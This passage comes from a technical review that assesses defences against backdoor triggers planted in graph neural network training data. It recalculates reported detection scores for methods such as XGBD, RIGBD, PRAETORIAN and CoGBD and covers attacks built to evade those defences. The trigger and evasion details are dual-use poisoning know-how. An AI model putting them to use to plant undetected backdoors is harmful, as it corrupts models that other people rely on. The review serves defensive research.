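3. Expand the subgraph by adding the neighbours of its nodes and every edge that touches one of its nodes.
4. Feed the expanded subgraph to the helper model and compute the loss for the graph's training label. Flag the graph if the loss is 0.00001 or less, which means a probability of at least 99.999%.

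The expansion is meant to catch any part of the trigger that the explainer left out, but it also helps with triggers that depend on their host. The four trigger nodes in the ring total only 64 by themselves. Expanding them brings in the other six nodes and all but two of the 16 edges, which raises the total to 178. This is above the cut-off of 150, so the label is "harmless" again.

But in a graph this small, the expanded subgraph is almost the whole graph. A clean graph may then keep most of its evidence too, leaving the detector to rely on the helper model having learned the backdoored graphs better.

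It isn't obvious why the special loss should have that effect, since it penalises a loss of 0 as much as a loss of 1. But Guan and colleagues did measure the intended gap. The loss was below 0.005 for all the backdoored subgraphs and above 0.005 for more than 99% of the clean ones.

The explainer contributed most of the improvement. Ranking graphs by ordinary training loss gave an AUC of 0.81, and ranking them by the loss on the explanatory subgraph raised it to 0.92. The expansion added only 0.01, no more than the special loss did.

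### XGBD against its rivals

Guan and colleagues compared XGBD with the ES and with two methods developed for images. One was anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which flags the examples with the lowest training loss. The other was activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018).

Activation clustering assumes that a network gives backdoored examples and ordinary examples of the target class the same label for different reasons. The difference should show in the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which for a graph classifier summarise the whole graph. The method compresses these activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, it always finds two clusters,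 even in clean data, so it needs another rule to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The version Guan and colleagues used flags the smaller cluster if it holds at most 15% of the graphs, and otherwise declares every graph clean.

They poisoned 10% of the training graphs with three kinds of trigger: random subgraphs, triggers placed on the nodes that most influenced a clean model's predictions, and triggers made by Xi and colleagues' generator. Activation clustering doesn't produce a graded score, so its AUC can't be calculated.

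| Data and trigger | Clustering: accuracy | ABL: accuracy | ABL: AUC | ES: accuracy | ES: AUC | XGBD: accuracy | XGBD: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, random | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MUTAG, important nodes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MUTAG, generated | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| AIDS, random | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
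| AIDS, important nodes | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| AIDS, generated | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| ENZYMES, random | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ENZYMES, important nodes | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ENZYMES, generated | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

When 10% of the graphs are backdoored, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate. Activation clustering averaged 91%. Some of that accuracy may come from the 15% rule, since accuracy is exactly 90% whenever the rule labels all the graphs clean. These results are therefore very weak evidence that activation clustering works on graphs.

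Accuracy can also make a useful detector look useless. ABL flagged exactly 10% of the graphs, which happened to be the true share of backdoored graphs. Its accuracy of 89% therefore means that about 45% of the graphs it flagged were backdoored, compared with 10% for a random choice. ABL did better than chance, but the detector that never flags anything scores higher, at 90%.

XGBD's accuracy is more informative in some rows than in others. At 98% accuracy, the detector must have found at least 80% of the backdoored graphs, and at least 83% of the graphs it flagged must have been backdoored. At 92%, it could have found anywhere from 20% to all of the backdoored graphs.

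The AUC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the share of backdoored graphs. XGBD averaged 0.87, ABL 0.81 and the ES 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. XGBD was clearly ahead on ENZYMES and better on MUTAG, but on AIDS it tied with ABL for one trigger and did worse for the other two. An explainer therefore helped in most of these tests.

The ES did so badly partly because the test didn't match its design. Jiang and Li computed it with integrated gradients and applied it to incoming graphs. Guan and colleagues computed it with GNNExplainer and applied it to training graphs, using a cut-off from graphs outside the training set. A model is usually more confident about graphs it trained on, so clean training graphs may exceed such a cut-off more often. That could explain the accuracy of 44% on MUTAG, which is possible only if the detector flagged at least half of the clean graphs. The low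 AUC must have another cause, because AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. The change of explainer might be that cause, since GNNExplainer ranked edges much less accurately than a gradient method in tests by Nerini and colleagues.

### Seven metrics and a vote

Downer and colleagues concluded from their pictures of partly recovered triggers that no single output of an explainer was reliable enough. They combined seven metrics, most of them by-products of running GNNExplainer:

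| Metric | What it measures | Why a trigger might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The highest probability of any label for the explanatory subgraph alone | The trigger is a strong cue by itself |
| Explainability score | Fidelity+ minus fidelity− | The prediction depends on one small part |
| Connectivity | How many pairs of nodes in the explanatory subgraph share an edge in the original graph | Many triggers are connected, and so are the pieces of them that an explainer finds |
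| Node degree variance | How much the number of neighbours varies across the graph | The planted part differs from the rest |
| Subgraph node degree variance | The same, within the explanatory subgraph | As above |
| Elbow | When the explainer's loss curve flattens out | A simple trigger gives the explainer an easy target |
| Curvature | How sharply that curve bends | As above |

Node degree variance can be computed without an explainer. In the plain ring, every node has two neighbours, so the variance is zero. With the trigger added, four nodes have five neighbours and six have two, so the variance is 2.16. Part of the detector's success may therefore come from the unusual structure of poisoned graphs rather than from anything about the model.

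When a trigger was weak, the loss curve resembled that of a clean graph, and a metric value that should have risen sometimes fell. For the two loss-curve metrics, Downer and colleagues therefore measure how many standard deviations each value lies from the average for clean graphs.

The researchers then combine the seven metrics by voting. They first compute each metric for 50 graphs known to be clean. If a metric should be higher for backdoored graphs, a value above the 75th percentile of the clean values counts as a vote for "backdoored". If it should be lower, a value below the 25th percentile counts as a vote. A graph with at least $k$ votes out of seven is classified as backdoored.

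These cut-offs are lenient. By design, each metric votes against a quarter of the clean graphs, so with $k = 1$ the detector flags at least a quarter of them. If the metrics were independent, it would flag 87% of clean graphs with $k = 1$, 56% with $k = 2$, 24% with $k = 3$ and 7% with $k = 4$. The real figures will differ because the metrics are related.

Downer and colleagues report most of their results as F1 scores. If TP is the number of backdoored graphs that the detector flags, FP the number of clean graphs it flags and FN the number of backdoored graphs it misses, then

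$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

They prefer this to accuracy because accuracy makes a detector look better than it is when most graphs are clean, a problem that also applies to the comparison above. The table shows average F1 scores across datasets, using the best $k$ for each kind of trigger. TRAP changes each graph differently, and the last row covers random triggers placed on the nodes least important to a clean model.

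| Trigger | Best $k$ | Seven metrics | ES | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 0.809 | 0.537 | 0.608 |
| Clean-label | 1 | 0.828 | 0.506 | 0.571 |
| Motif | 1 | 0.744 | 0.286 | 0.193 |
| TRAP | 2 | 0.790 | 0.617 | 0.450 |
| Least important nodes | 2 | 0.797 | 0.569 | 0.741 |

A trigger designed to avoid explanation lowered the best average F1 to 0.723. Detection still worked, since flagging every graph in that test would have scored only about 0.62.

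The choice of explainer also affected the results. PGExplainer and CaptumExplainer each support only five of the metrics. For random triggers on MUTAG, the best F1 was 0.91 with GNNExplainer, 0.77 with CaptumExplainer and 0.76 with PGExplainer.

### How many of the graphs were backdoored?

F1 ignores clean graphs that the detector correctly leaves alone. This makes it useful when backdoored graphs are rare, but misleading when they are common. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information at all gets its highest expected F1 by labelling every example positive. If a share $b$ of the graphs is backdoored, flagging all of them gives

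$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

This is 0.18 when 10% of the graphs are backdoored and 0.95 when 90% are. An F1 of 0.8 could therefore be excellent or below this baseline, depending on $b$.

We can estimate $b$ from the accuracies that Downer and colleagues list alongside their F1 scores. With $k = 7$ the detector flags almost nothing, so its accuracy is roughly the share of clean graphs. For clean-label triggers that accuracy was 0.129, so about 87% of the graphs were backdoored. Flagging every graph would have scored an F1 of about 0.93, well above the reported 0.828.

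The same calculation works for the other triggers. The "trivial" accuracy in the table comes from flagging everything or nothing, whichever is better.

| Trigger | Estimated share backdoored | F1 from flagging everything | Best reported F1 | Trivial accuracy | Best reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Clean-label | 87% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
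| Motif | 58% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| TRAP | 56% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Least important nodes | 48% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The detector clearly beats the trivial baseline on both F1 and accuracy for random triggers and for triggers on the least important nodes. It also beats the baseline for TRAP, but by a smaller margin. For motif triggers, its F1 is practically the same as flagging everything would give, but its accuracy is 12 percentage points above the baseline, so it does pick up some signal. For the clean-label attack, it doesn't beat the baseline on either measure.

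These shares are estimates, and they would be slightly too low if the detector caught a few graphs even with $k = 7$, as it seems to have done for TRAP. The reported scores are also averages over many experiments, and the share may have varied between them. Neither problem is large enough to make the clean-label result a good one.

Another experiment in the paper supports this reading of the clean-label scores. Downer and colleagues tried other percentiles as cut-offs, and the F1 for clean-label triggers rose as the cut-offs became more lenient, from 0.535 at the 95th percentile to 0.871 at the 75th and 0.933 at the 50th, always with a single vote required. At the 50th percentile, each metric flags half of the clean graphs, so a single-vote rule would flag over 99% of them if the metrics were independent. Flagging every graph would give almost exactly the same F1 as the 50th-percentile cut-off.

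The researchers suggest that requiring only one vote works best because clean-label triggers are subtle and change few of the metrics. The high share of backdoored graphs is enough to explain this result, because with so many of them, almost any rule that flags more graphs gets a higher F1.

The estimated shares don't match the paper's description of the data. Downer and colleagues put triggers in 20% of the training graphs in their main experiments, and one plot caption gives the same share. If 20% of the evaluated graphs had been backdoored, a detector that flagged almost no graphs would have been about 80% accurate. The reported accuracies with $k = 7$ are between 13% and 55%, so they must come from a different mix of graphs.

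### What the detector would do with a real training set

The accuracies can also be combined with F1 scores to estimate roughly how many graphs of each kind the detector flags. Downer and colleagues list the F1 scores separately, for experiments with 20% poisoning. The estimate assumes that the accuracies come from the same experiments, which is consistent with the numbers.

For random triggers with $k = 2$, the detector's accuracy is 0.801, so it misclassified 19.9% of the graphs. Its F1 is 0.81, which, by the definition of F1, implies that it correctly flagged about 42% of all the graphs. Since 47% were backdoored, it found about 90% of the backdoored graphs and missed the rest, which were 4% or 5% of all the graphs. The other errors, about 15% of all the graphs, were false alarms, so it wrongly flagged nearly 30% of the clean graphs.

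| Trigger ($k = 2$) | Backdoored graphs flagged | Clean graphs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 90% | about 30% |
| Clean-label | about 55% | about 35% |
| Motif | about 80% | about 45% |
| TRAP | about 85% | about 45% |
| Least important nodes | about 90% | about 40% |

The detector flags backdoored graphs slightly more often than clean ones even when the triggers are clean-label, so the metrics may carry some information about these triggers. The reported F1 scores are no evidence of this, however, because they compare poorly with the scores from simply flagging every graph.

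In practice, far fewer graphs would be backdoored. Suppose an attacker has put random triggers in 200 of 2,000 training graphs. At the rates above, the detector would flag about 180 of those 200, along with 540 of the 1,800 clean graphs. Only a quarter of the flagged graphs would be backdoored, and the F1 would be 0.39 rather than 0.81. A defender who deleted every flagged graph would lose 30% of the clean data and still have 20 backdoored graphs left. For clean-label triggers, about 15% of the flagged graphs would be backdoored, hardly more than the 10% expected from flagging graphs at random.

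Downer and colleagues repeated their experiments with only 10% of the training graphs poisoned. With $k = 2$, the average F1 for random triggers fell from 0.81 to 0.76, which they take as a sign that the detector remains viable at realistic poisoning rates. But if the evaluated graphs had contained triggers at the same rate as the training graphs, the F1 of a detector with fixed error rates like those above would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.39. The smaller fall suggests that the share of backdoored graphs in the evaluation stayed high. The experiment shows that a model trained on fewer triggers still produces distinctive metrics, but not that the detector would raise few false alarms in practice.

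The rival detectors' low scores need the same caution. With one exception, the average F1 scores for the ES and XGBD are lower than a detector would get by flagging every graph. But a strict detector also gets a low F1 when many graphs are backdoored. XGBD's score of 0.193 for motif triggers could come from finding 11% of the backdoored graphs with no false alarms, or from finding more of them with many false alarms. The score shows that XGBD worked poorly at the cut-off used, but only an AUC could show whether it also ranked the graphs poorly.

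XGBD also did worse here than in its creators' own tests. They reported 98% accuracy for random triggers on MUTAG with 10% of graphs backdoored, which corresponds to an F1 of about 0.9. Downer and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.79 on the same dataset, although their larger share of backdoored graphs should have made a high F1 easier to reach. They used a much wider range of triggers, including very sparse ones, and XGBD tends to do better when triggers are larger and denser.

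### Who chooses the cut-off?

The results above use the value of $k$ that worked best for each kind of trigger. Choosing that value requires knowing which graphs are backdoored, which the detector is supposed to determine. The best value also varies between datasets. With $k = 4$, the detector reached an F1 of 0.911 for random triggers on MUTAG, the highest score for that attack, but only 0.586 on DBLP.

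Downer and colleagues recommend $k = 2$ as a general setting, which changes the results little. It lowers the average F1 for random triggers from 0.809 to 0.786 and puts the clean-label score further below the score from flagging every graph.

The advantage over the rival detectors also remains. The researchers count 34 wins in 36 combinations of trigger and dataset, but two of those combinations have no results, so the correct count is 32 of 34. With $k$ fixed at 2, the seven metrics still outperform both rivals in 30 of the 34. ES alone did better for TRAP on both sets of film-collaboration networks.

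XGBD has the same difficulty with its loss cut-off. Guan and colleagues chose 0.00001 because the backdoored subgraphs in their data had losses near zero and the clean ones had much higher ones. A defender can't make that comparison. Accuracy was stable for cut-offs below 0.01, so the exact choice matters less, at least for the triggers they tested. They leave setting the cut-off automatically to future work.

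The ES and the seven-metric vote also need graphs that are certainly clean. Using 20 clean graphs instead of 50 lowered the best average F1 for random triggers from 0.81 to 0.76, so a small number may be enough. It is harder to be certain that the graphs are clean. A defender who distrusts a training set can't simply take the clean graphs from it, and graphs from another source may differ from the training graphs for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Each metric would then vote against more or fewer than a quarter of the clean training graphs.

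### What a flag says about the trigger

A high ES or a low loss in XGBD means that a small part of the graph is enough, or nearly enough, to account for the prediction. A planted trigger can cause this, but so can a real chemical pattern. For example, if a model has correctly learned that nitro groups make molecules mutagenic, its prediction for a molecule with a nitro group may depend on just the three atoms in that group.

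XGBD does at least produce a candidate trigger, the subgraph responsible for the low loss, but the expansion makes it less precise. In the ring, the expanded subgraph contains every node, so it no longer shows which four belong to the trigger.

The seven-metric vote is even less informative. If a graph's two votes come from node degree variance and the elbow of the loss curve, the graph has an uneven structure and GNNExplainer's loss settled unusually early or late. Neither fact identifies particular edges or the label the attacker wanted.

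Some flags may not involve a working backdoor. In the experiments, a flag counts as correct if the graph contains a trigger, even if the model doesn't use it. Node degree variance is the same whether or not the model has learned the trigger. The clean-label attacks by Downer and colleagues often failed, so some of those models may have made little use of the trigger, and a correct flag could be evidence only of a trigger in the data.

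Likewise, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a graph is clean, especially if the trigger may be small. Downer and colleagues found that their detector did worse with smaller triggers and less successful attacks, and Guan and colleagues found XGBD less stable with smaller and sparser triggers.

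## Can removing edges and neighbours expose a trigger?

An explainer's output depends partly on its penalties and size limits. A more direct approach is to remove parts of the graph, rerun the model and see which predictions change. Several defences for node classification do this on the training graph to look for victim nodes, and sometimes trigger nodes too.

Researchers mostly test these defences against SBA, which attaches random subgraphs, and against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, which generate their triggers. UGBA makes its trigger nodes resemble the victim, and DPGBA makes them resemble ordinary nodes.

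### Dropping edges at random

In most of these attacks, a single edge joins the trigger to the victim. Deleting that edge disconnects the trigger, so it should change the victim's prediction much more than deleting an ordinary edge would. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, using 565 DPGBA triggers on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers.

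Deleting one edge at a time stops working when two edges join the trigger to the victim, because the remaining edge keeps the backdoor active. In that case, most trigger edges on OGB-arxiv looked no different from clean ones. The same redundancy hid the trigger's six edges in the ring.

Their method, RIGBD, therefore drops many edges at once. It deletes each edge with probability $\beta$, reruns the backdoored model, and repeats this $K$ times. The score of node $i$ is

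$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}(p_i, p_i^k)$$

where $p_i$ holds the label probabilities for the full graph and $p_i^k$ those in round $k$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The researchers used $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$.

Suppose a single edge attaches a trigger to node 1 of the plain ring, giving it two clean neighbours and one trigger neighbour, and that losing this edge lowers the probability of the target label from 0.98 to 0.05. Each round without the edge adds 2.84 to the score. RIGBD restores a node's edges if it has dropped all of them, so the trigger edge is missing on average in three rounds out of eight, or 7.5 out of 20, and the expected score is about 21. A clean node whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85 in every round scores only 0.2.

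With two edges between the trigger and node 1, both are missing in 3.75 rounds on average, which is still enough to notice. With five edges, the average is less than half a round, so RIGBD could miss a trigger attached by several edges. It would also never disconnect the trigger from a victim that has no clean neighbours.

Clean nodes might also change their predictions when they lose half their neighbours. To limit this, RIGBD ignores a node's own features during the test and combines only those of its neighbours. Each neighbour is equally likely to be removed, so the expected average of the remaining neighbours' features stays the same. If the node's own features were included, they would count for more whenever it lost neighbours.

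Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a clean node's representation moves from its expected value when edges are removed. It has much the same form as the bound for clean-label attacks, and it is also uninformative for a typical node on Cora, where it is above 1. On OGB-arxiv, the bound is informative only if a node has at least 12 neighbours left, and the average node has only about 14 before RIGBD drops half of them. The bound also covers only a single layer. The difference that the researchers measured is better evidence that clean nodes react less.

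RIGBD then ranks the nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target label. If a clean node with a different label ranked first, the method would target the wrong label. It goes down the list until it reaches two consecutive nodes without the target label, and flags every node above them. Finally, it trains a new model with a penalty for assigning the target label to the flagged nodes.

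The researchers tested RIGBD against three attacks, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, on six networks. Without a defence, the ASR was between 75% and 100%. RIGBD reduced it to 0.34% or less in every case, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 percentage points. On OGB-arxiv, RIGBD flagged between 85% and 96% of the victims, and at least 90% of the nodes it flagged were victims.

### When other teams tested RIGBD

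Three teams introducing competing defences got different results with RIGBD: Pan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*. The table covers the 12 combinations of attack and dataset that all four papers share, which are three attacks on each of Cora, Pubmed, OGB-arxiv and Flickr, a network of images.

| Tested by | Average ASR with RIGBD | Highest ASR with RIGBD |
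|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Pan and colleagues | 5.1% | 13.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 17.5% | 99.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 65.1% | 95.9% |

RIGBD performed worse than the third row suggests. In six of the 12 cases, the repaired model rarely predicted the target label, but its clean accuracy was also below 7%. For two attacks on Pubmed, RIGBD had flagged every victim along with about 99 clean nodes for each victim. Training against all those labels evidently made the model far less accurate than random guessing among Pubmed's three classes.

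Yang and colleagues suspect that RIGBD is sensitive to attack strength. When they reduced the number of UGBA victims from 40 to 10 and changed a pruning threshold, the remaining ASR rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. They also suggest that dense triggers have enough spare edges to keep working when some are dropped.

Neither explanation accounts for the different results against GTA on OGB-arxiv. Both teams used 565 victims there, and Yang and colleagues describe GTA's trigger as a single node per victim. Yet RIGBD left an ASR of 95% in Yang and colleagues' test and 0.01% in the original test. Implementation details probably matter a great deal, so a defender should not expect RIGBD's near-perfect results outside favourable settings.

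### Must a trigger be influential or correlated?

Yang and colleagues designed their own defence, PRAETORIAN, around something every successful trigger needs: it has to shift the victim's prediction a long way. Its nodes can do this individually or in combination. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the victim's logits, the raw scores behind its label probabilities, when only the part $S$ of the trigger $T$ is present. The researchers divide up the total change with Harsanyi dividends, which, like Shapley values, come from game theory:

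$$\Phi_S = \Delta(S) - \sum_{R \subsetneq S} \Phi_R$$

The dividend $\Phi_S$ is what the parts in $S$ add together, beyond what all its smaller subsets already add. External influence (EI) is the sum of the dividends for single parts, and internal correlation (IC) is the sum of the rest:

$$EI = \sum_{t \in T} \Phi_{\{t\}}, \qquad IC = \sum_{|S| \ge 2} \Phi_S, \qquad \Delta(T) = EI + IC$$

The ring's effect on the toy model's total can be divided in the same way. Each of the trigger's six edges raises the total by 14 when added alone, so EI is 6 × 14 = 84. Adding all six together raises it by 108, so IC is the remaining 24, which arises because edges that share a node reinforce each other.

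The argument assumes that a trigger with a high ASR produces a change of at least some detectable size $\Theta$. EI and IC add up to this change, so at least one of them must have a size of $\Theta/2$ or more. In the ring, one of them must be at least 54, and EI meets that minimum.

This is correct, but it would be true of any division into two parts. It also limits only the totals, whereas a detector has to score individual nodes. Suppose ten trigger nodes each add 1 to the target label's logit and don't interact. EI is then 10 and IC is 0, but no single node has an influence above 1. This example contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that spreading influence over many weak nodes necessarily increases IC. A larger trigger may well be easier to notice, but only experiments can show that.

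Calculating the dividends exactly would mean testing every subset of the trigger, and the defender doesn't know which nodes belong to it. PRAETORIAN therefore gives every node two approximate scores:

$$S_{ext}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \left(\text{KL}(y_j, \bar{y}_j) + \text{JS}(y_j, \bar{y}_j)\right), \qquad S_{int}(i) = \frac{1}{L_{int}(i)}$$

For the external score, the method hides node $i$'s features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change, from $y_j$ to $\bar{y}_j$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. For the internal score, the method hides the same features and uses an autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing features, to reconstruct them from the surrounding graph. The internal score is high when the reconstruction error, $L_{int}(i)$, is low.

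The internal score is a loose substitute for IC because it doesn't involve the classifier at all. It relies on the trigger being a distinctive pattern that the autoencoder can learn. The two scores nevertheless complement each other, as the share of trigger nodes found on OGB-arxiv shows:

| Attack | Internal score only | External score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 83% | 0% | 83% |
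| GTA | 0% | 89% | 89% |
| UGBA | 91% | 0% | 91% |
| DPGBA | 87% | 0% | 87% |

Hiding one node of a fully connected DPGBA trigger changes little, because the other nodes still activate the backdoor. A GTA trigger has only one node, so hiding it leaves no other trigger nodes to activate the backdoor, but also none from which to reconstruct it. Which score works better also depends on the dataset. On Pubmed, the external score detected 92% of UGBA's trigger nodes, while the internal score detected only 19%.

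After combining the scores, PRAETORIAN places its cut-off at the largest gap in the ranking. It then trains a new model to unlearn the link between the flagged nodes and the target label. The average attack success rate across four attacks and four networks fell from 85.0% to 0.55%. Clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for a model trained on clean data.

Yang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to weaken both scores. Against single-node clean-label triggers on Cora, PRAETORIAN found as few as 18% of the trigger nodes, and up to 18.1% of the attacks still succeeded. Noisier triggers reached an ASR of 80% only when the attacker used many victims or very large triggers. Doing so lowered clean accuracy on Cora by at least 10 percentage points, which a defender might notice. On Pubmed they reported a loss of at least 2 points, so the attacker may face a much milder trade-off there.

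### Triggers that look too much alike

Two other defences search the data for signs of a trigger without measuring which nodes influence a prediction. Liu and colleagues compared the trigger nodes attached to different victims. On Cora, almost all the trigger nodes from GTA and DPGBA had practically the same features, even though generators are supposed to tailor each trigger to its victim. UGBA's trigger nodes varied more, but still less than clean nodes. The trigger nodes also tended to have the same number of neighbours.

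The SimGuard defence groups nodes with very similar features and flags a group if its nodes all have nearly the same number of neighbours. The neighbour count matters in networks such as OGB-arxiv, where many clean nodes also have similar features. For triggers such as UGBA's, which don't form tight groups, SimGuard adds a score based on each node's distance from a sample of clean nodes. It then trains a detector that can remove triggers from new graphs.

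SimGuard can show an investigator a repeated pattern, which reveals more about what the trigger looks like than a list of victims does. In principle it could also find clean-label triggers, because it doesn't depend on how the model treats them. For the same reason, a match doesn't show that the model learned the pattern. Harmless near-duplicates, such as accounts created from a template, might also match. The method looks for attached nodes, so it can't detect an attack that changes only the victim's features. It would also miss a trigger that truly varied between victims, because the attached nodes would not form a group.

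### Nodes that don't match their neighbours

Pan and colleagues designed their defence, CoGBD, to cover feature-only triggers as well as attached subgraphs. It relies on feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features $x_v$ and the combined features of its neighbours:

$$H(v) = \text{sim}\left(x_v, \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

One argument is that any effective backdoor lowers the average similarity of the affected nodes. With SPEAR, a feature-only attack, the size of the gap varied by dataset. Clean nodes averaged 0.81 and SPEAR's victims 0.09 on OGB-arxiv, but the averages on Flickr were 0.32 and 0.31. UGBA's trigger nodes were also close to clean ones on OGB-arxiv, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. Even a large difference between averages doesn't guarantee that a detector can separate individual nodes.

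CoGBD therefore trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and those of its neighbourhood, instead of using the similarity directly. It flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, then trains a new model that gives less weight to suspicious labels.

RIGBD defends poorly against SPEAR because dropping edges cannot remove a trigger in the victim's own features. With RIGBD, the ASR was between 62% and almost 100% on the four networks. CoGBD reduced it to 0% on three of them and to 7.3% on Pubmed.

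CoGBD is less precise at identifying the victims. Flagging 3% of the OGB-arxiv training graph selects about 4,000 nodes, of which at most 565 can be SPEAR victims. On Flickr, at most 160 of the more than 2,100 flagged nodes were victims. An investigator would still have to find out which of those nodes carried a trigger and which features it changed.

PRAETORIAN's internal score and CoGBD seem to contradict each other, since one flags nodes that are easy to reconstruct and the other flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct, yet both work well against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. A likely explanation is that features can be predictable without being similar. If the same three trigger nodes repeatedly appear together, an autoencoder can learn to infer one from the other two even when their features differ. How easily it does so depends on how the researchers train it, so neither low nor high reconstruction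 error is a general sign of a trigger.

### A clean-label attack that RIGBD doesn't stop

The 2026 clean-label study by Zhang and colleagues contains the strongest evidence against relying on edge dropping. When three earlier attacks were restricted to clean labels, RIGBD, an edge-dropping defence, cut their attack success rates on OGB-arxiv to between 0.01% and 0.19%. The study's new attack makes the model treat the trigger as more important, and RIGBD lowered its success rate only from 98% to 93.23%.

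This may be because RIGBD examines training nodes, and in a clean-label attack their clean neighbours may be enough to keep the target label without the trigger. Otherwise, removing a trigger that matters more to the model should cause a larger change.

That can't be the whole explanation, since RIGBD stopped the earlier clean-label attacks. Those attacks were weaker, with ASRs between 26% and 70% against an undefended GCN, and may have been easier to unlearn. We can't tell from the ASR alone whether RIGBD failed to find the new attack's victims or found them and failed to repair the model.

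Zhang and colleagues also tried four defences of their own that discourage a model from relying too heavily on particular nodes, but the attack's ASR stayed above 80% against all of them. Yang and colleagues found no public code for attacks designed to use clean labels, so they adapted UGBA and DPGBA to test PRAETORIAN on clean-label triggers. PRAETORIAN's performance against the new attack is therefore unknown.

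### What an investigator learns from a removal test

RIGBD identifies nodes whose predictions depend on a few of their edges, but its score doesn't show which edges. PRAETORIAN's external score is more specific because it measures how much hiding one node changes the predictions for its neighbours. An investigator can then remove groups of neighbours from a suspicious node until its label changes, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

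A large effect doesn't prove an attack. Hiding a heavily cited paper in a citation network may change the predictions for many papers around it, and Yang and colleagues warn that PRAETORIAN could flag such hubs. The size of the effect also doesn't reveal the rule that the model learned. In the ring example, finding that rule required the earlier edge swap, which broke up the trigger but left the label unchanged.

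A low ASR after a defence is also weak evidence that the defence found the triggers. With gentler settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 2$), RIGBD identified only 17.4% of the victims in one test on OGB-arxiv, but its special training still lowered the ASR to 1.86%. Normal training after removing the triggers it had found left an ASR of about 80%. Conversely, PRAETORIAN found more than 90% of the trigger nodes on average, yet normal retraining after removing the flagged nodes left an average ASR of 66%.

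Some triggers can work even on a model trained without them. RIGBD reports that after every DPGBA trigger was removed from Cora, a newly trained model still gave the target label to 35% of test nodes with a trigger. DPGBA's triggers resemble ordinary neighbours from the target class, so part of their effect comes from what the model has correctly learned about that class and can't be explained by finding poisoned training nodes.

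To check whether a defence undoes a trigger's effect, Liu and colleagues measure how many attacked nodes return to the label they had before the attack. When they gave RIGBD's training step a perfect list of victims for GTA on Cora, the attack success rate fell to 0%, but only 16% of the nodes regained their earlier label. SimGuard, which removes the trigger nodes, restored the earlier label for all of them.

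The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. With SimGuard, 99.8% of the nodes that DPGBA attacked on Flickr returned to their earlier label, yet the ASR was still 86%, which on its own suggests that the defence failed. If both figures describe the same nodes, the model must have given most of them the target label before anyone attached a trigger.

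## Can the trigger be recovered from the trained model?

Someone who has only a trained GNN, and perhaps a few clean graphs, can run the model on any graph, including ones they make up. They can therefore search for inputs that produce a given label. Some researchers use such searches to explain a model's overall behavior, and others use them to look for a backdoor.

### Generating a graph for each label

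A model-level explainer by Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, builds a graph that a trained graph classifier $f$ assigns to a chosen class $c$ with the highest possible probability:

$$G^* = \arg\max_G P(f(G) = c)$$

XGNN starts from a single node and adds one edge at a time. At each step, a second neural network, the generator, picks a node in the current graph and joins it to another node or to a new one, such as a carbon atom. An edge is either added or not, so this choice has no gradient, and the generator is trained by trial and reward instead. The main reward is the probability of class $c$ minus $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of classes, so it is positive only if the graph scores better than chance. The total reward also rises if ten trial completions of the graph score well, and falls if the graph breaks rules such as the limit on how many bonds an atom can form. If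 the total is negative, XGNN undoes the step.

On synthetic graphs labelled by whether they contained a cycle, the graphs XGNN generated for the "cyclic" class always had cycles and those for the "acyclic" class never did. On MUTAG, its graphs for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and nitro groups. But the patterns changed with the starting atom. When generation started from carbon, chlorine seemed to be a sign of the non-mutagenic class, yet with other starting atoms XGNN also generated graphs with chlorine that the model classified as mutagenic.

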